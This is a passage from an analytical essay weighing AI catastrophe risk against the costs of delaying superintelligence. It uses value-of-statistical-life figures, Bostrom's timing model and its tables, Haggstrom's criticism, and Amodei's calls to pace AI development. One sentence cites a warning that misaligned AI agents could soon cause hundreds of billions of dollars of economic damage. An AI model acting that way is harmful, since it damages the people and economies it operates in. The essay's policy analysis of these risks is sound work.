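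Ord also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would justify as much spending as the paper claims. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and a VSL about a fifth as high, so the package would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much to the British government. Even the paper's higher estimate of the benefit, $8.05 trillion, would shrink to $322 billion, less than the $400 billion cost. He added that the package as a whole could pass the test even if some individual measures fail it.

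Thornley answered that the main calculation was deliberately cautious and that several countries could share the cost. When Ord pointed out how hard international agreements are to reach, Thornley mentioned the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sunstein says the protocol succeeded because cutting these chemicals was in America's interest even if no other country joined. The objection about small countries matters less for a ban, since population and the VSL have little effect on the ban's break-even risk.

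Ord and Thornley came closer to agreeing about democracy. Ord denied that campaigning for future people is undemocratic, and pointed out that voters admire leaders who were ahead of public opinion, for example in ending slavery. Thornley agreed about campaigning but objected to governments imposing burdens far beyond what citizens would be willing to pay. Ord accepted that halving incomes to lower existential risk by one in a million would be a problem.

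### Whether the agreement survives a ban

This exchange was about budgets, and the claim that the two approaches reduce risk almost equally is much weaker for a ban. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to put the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade at about 1.85%, and they expect their package to reduce it by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI over a century, which is about 1 point per decade if the risk is spread evenly, as they assume. A ban that worked would therefore remove between two and ten times as much risk as the whole package. If a ban fails the cost-benefit test, the measures that pass will reduce risk far less than a longtermist government could.

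The two approaches can also conflict directly. Suppose researchers have already reduced the catastrophe risk to 5%, and another 30 years of work would reduce it to 1%. A longtermist would easily favor waiting, because it would raise humanity's chance of a good long future by about 3 percentage points, even after allowing for Ord's estimates of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. But if superintelligence would bring immediate rejuvenation, and the death rate until then is constant, people now alive would lose about a third of their expected discounted life by waiting.

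Strong enough concern for humanity's survival could close this gap. In the middle case of the worked appraisal, a ban fails the cost-benefit test at a catastrophe risk of 10%. It would pass if the average American valued humanity's survival as much as 18 discounted years of their own life, and so would pay about $1,100 to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley suggested $5 a year for refuges. If people's true willingness to pay is anywhere near that, their compromise would require longtermists to stop campaigning for a ban that longtermists might think protects a tenth of the future's value. It is hard to see why longtermists would agree, and present people have good reason to worry that they won't.

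At a catastrophe risk of 30%, the middle case favours a ban even after counting unlimited income, so a ban may be the better choice under both approaches. They could still differ on whether it should be permanent, but a condition for lifting it could serve as a compromise. Present people would lose almost nothing from such a condition if nobody met it for a century, and they would benefit if somebody met it safely much sooner. For a longtermist who thinks humanity needs superintelligence, the condition could save most of the future. A longtermist who thinks humanity can flourish without superintelligence might still want a permanent ban, for fear that a later government would decide too early that the condition had been met.

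## How the accelerationist claim compares

Some longtermists oppose a permanent ban because it might deprive humanity of its long-run future. Accelerationists oppose the ban mainly because advanced AI might save people who are dying now, and they want companies to build it as fast as possible.

### The claim that delay kills

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, made the claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called it a form of murder to prevent AI that would have saved people. TechRadar quotes his examples of deaths that AI could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Preventing the deaths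 in his examples also seems to require much less than superintelligence. For instance, a ban confined to superintelligence would still let carmakers develop self-driving cars.

Bostrom makes a more careful case from the interests of people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic feels the same urgency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yet he calls for slower progress.

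Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether delay harms anyone. One critic of acceleration argued that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't harmed the patients, whereas a factory that gives people cancer has harmed them. A defender of acceleration answered that a government blocking medical progress is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies.

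Cost-benefit analysis counts a death the same way whatever caused it. This helps the accelerationist claim, because deaths from delaying superintelligence count in full, but so do deaths from launching it. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a launch would kill 33 million Americans in expectation.

### What a year of American deaths is worth

Roughly 3 million Americans die each year. At the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, preventing all those deaths would be worth about $43 trillion, or one and a half times American GDP. Shulman and Thornley's projection for the next decade implies only about 2.1 million deaths a year, but preventing them would still be worth $30 trillion. If a one-year slowdown cost that much, it would be far more expensive than any ordinary regulation.

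The $43 trillion assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, including those of 95-year-olds. If it only halved the death rate, the figure would fall to $21 trillion. The VSL also values each death as if the person were about 40. If new medicine gave the people who die each year an average of ten more years, those years would be worth about $16 trillion at HHS's $611,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate. If the medicine rejuvenated them, their added years would be worth about $60 trillion, so the $43 trillion could also be too low.

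It also assumes that cures arrive at once, though this matters less than it seems. Suppose cures take ten years to develop after a launch. People who die during those ten years would die with or without a slowdown. A one-year slowdown still delays the cures by a year, so it adds one year's deaths, but a decade later. At a 3% discount rate, those deaths are valued at $32 trillion today. Whether slowing AI would delay cures at all matters more. If clinical trials and factories limit how fast medicine advances, slowing AI by a year might delay cures by only a few months.

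The accelerationist claim's most important assumption is that building superintelligence carries no risk of catastrophe. About three million Americans, or 0.9% of the population, die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every ordinary death from the day it launched, a one-year pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points would save as many lives as it lost.

### Opposing a ban and favouring speed

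Many people who oppose a permanent ban also want AI companies to go faster, but these are separate positions. Suppose the catastrophe risk is 10%, a successful launch brings immediate rejuvenation, and the discount rate on life-years is 3%. If Americans would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, a permanent ban costs them about $1,200 trillion. A one-year delay that makes AI no safer costs them about $29 trillion at the current American death rate, roughly 2% as much. A government could therefore reject the ban and still accept a delay for a fairly small gain in safety.

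Bostrom's timing model shows how small that gain can be. As before, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the discount rate on life-years. His equations imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* falls each year by more than

*m*₀ − *m*₁ − *p* × (*m*₀ + *r*).

The first part, *m*₀ − *m*₁, is the extra share of people who die during a year of waiting. The rest of the formula reduces the estimated loss from waiting, because some of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway, and everyone else gets a year of life before facing the risk.

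With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%, a catastrophe risk of 10% and a discount rate of 3%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1.9 percentage points. If the risk is 20%, a reduction of 1.3 points is enough. If the risk is above 44%, the break-even level for immediate rejuvenation, delay is worthwhile even if AI gets no safer.

The figure of 1.9 points is probably too high because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The effect of a short delay depends on the current death rate, which is much lower. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, and the American rate is about 0.9%.

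| Assumptions, at a 10% risk and a 3% discount rate | Cut in *p* that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5% death rate, immediate rejuvenation | 1.9 points |
| 2.5% death rate, even chance of rejuvenation | 1.0 point |
| American death rate, immediate rejuvenation | 0.4 points |
| American death rate, immediate rejuvenation and unlimited consumption | 0.9 points |
| American death rate, even chance of rejuvenation | 0.1 points |

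The fourth row uses Jones's wellbeing function with *γ* = 2, in which unlimited consumption makes a year of life one-sixth better. The last row treats Americans as having exactly 40 years left if rejuvenation fails.

By the same formula, at the American death rate, a one-year delay does more harm than good when the catastrophe risk is below about 0.8%, even if the delay makes AI completely safe. With the 2.5% rate, the limit is a little over 2%. Accelerationists who think the risk is that low have a sound argument against pausing if they are right about rejuvenation.

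### How long to wait

A year's delay may pay several times over if safety research keeps making progress. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and derives the best time to launch. With a 3% discount rate, and life after the launch longer but no better, his formula gives these delays in years:

| Catastrophe risk today | Risk falls by 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
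|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10% | none | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Most of the delays are short. If research reduces the risk very quickly, there is soon no reason to wait longer. If it reduces the risk slowly, waiting gains little, unless the risk is so high that people would rather postpone superintelligence anyway. The delays also depend on the 2.5% death rate. With the American death rate, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by 20% a year rises from seven months to about five years.

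Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady safety progress. Until somebody can build a dangerous system, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it in a controlled setting and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects safety progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then much slower as researchers run out of tractable problems. In most of the scenarios he tries, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists.

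He also finds that speeding up the earlier stage can be worthwhile because it brings this productive period sooner. In one case, the system would be ready in five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Accelerationists can cite his advice to move quickly, but not his advice to pause.

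In another version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. But these tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and that difference could determine whether a launch is worthwhile.

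Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should impose such a pause. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks current leads are a few months at most.

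### Haggstrom's criticism

Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He notes that Bostrom's paper includes cases where launching at once is best despite a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic timing model, this happens only if later years count as much as earlier ones and safety research achieves almost nothing. A government that discounted life-years at 3% would never accept a 95% risk for longer life alone.

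Haggstrom's main complaint is that the paper leaves out future generations while giving Bostrom a way to avoid responsibility for its conclusions. If readers object that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring the implications of a person-affecting view. Haggstrom compares this to a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when a catastrophe might prevent them from publishing the sequel. He also worries that policymakers will take the results literally.

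Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers. He said that a person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible morality, and that such components are worth examining one at a time. In earlier papers he worked out the consequences of caring about all future people, which he considers even further from how governments decide. One reader replied that Bostrom makes some unconditional claims in the new paper. For example, he says that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, without adding that this holds only on one moral view.

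That reader has a point about the wording, although the paper also states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Leaving out future generations also changes the numbers. If the average person valued humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay would fall from 1.9 points to 1.2.

Haggstrom also criticised Amodei for insisting on pushing ahead in an earlier essay, and feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage him. But in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown.

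### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei now wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind partly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

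In the timing model, if the catastrophe risk is 10% and the death rate is 2.5%, a one-year delay is justified only if it cuts the risk to about 8%, and a two-year delay only if it cuts the risk to about 6%. At the American death rate, the risk only has to fall to 9.5% for a one-year delay and 9.1% for a two-year delay. Halving the risk would justify a two-year delay if the initial risk was above about 8%, or about 3% at the American rate. So if the AI researchers' median of 10% is roughly right, and "greatly" means at least by half, Amodei's slowdown is justified under this model.

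He is concerned with more than extinction, which is one reason for caution. He warns, for example, that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Preventing that would be worthwhile, but $500 billion is only about 1% of the value of the American lives lost in a year. A slowdown that mostly prevented cyberattacks might not lower *p* enough for its benefits to exceed its costs.

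Amodei and Bostrom also disagree about when to slow down. Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches critical capabilities, and describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into building AI well. Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to begin only after the dangerous system exists. If Amodei is right, researchers could already be making the rapid progress that Bostrom expects later. And if AI systems start to improve their successors very quickly, there may be little time to pause at the last stage.

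Neither of them wants to stop for good. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Amodei as saying that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the same essay disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

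### Which disagreements are about facts

Standard appraisal supports the accelerationist claim that delay has costs. At a 10% risk, it also supports accelerationists in opposing a permanent ban, at least under the worked appraisal's middle assumptions. It doesn't support the claim that every slowdown causes a net loss of life, because at that risk even a modest gain in safety can justify a year's delay.

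Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The defender of acceleration who used the surgeon example conceded that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He and a supporter of pausing could agree that present people matter most and still reach opposite conclusions because one puts *p* at 0.5% and the other at 20%. They might also disagree about how much a year of research would improve safety, or about whether medicine needs superintelligence.

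Evidence cannot settle whether people should risk their lives for a chance at longer ones, how much future generations matter, or whether anyone may take the risk without the public's consent. People would still disagree about these questions even if they all accepted the same value of *p*.

Another factual question is how competition would affect *p* during a delay. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Bostrom suggests that the two countries could instead suspend large training runs together for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. If one side slowed down alone and a less careful developer took the lead, *p* might rise during the delay, and people would have waited without any benefit.
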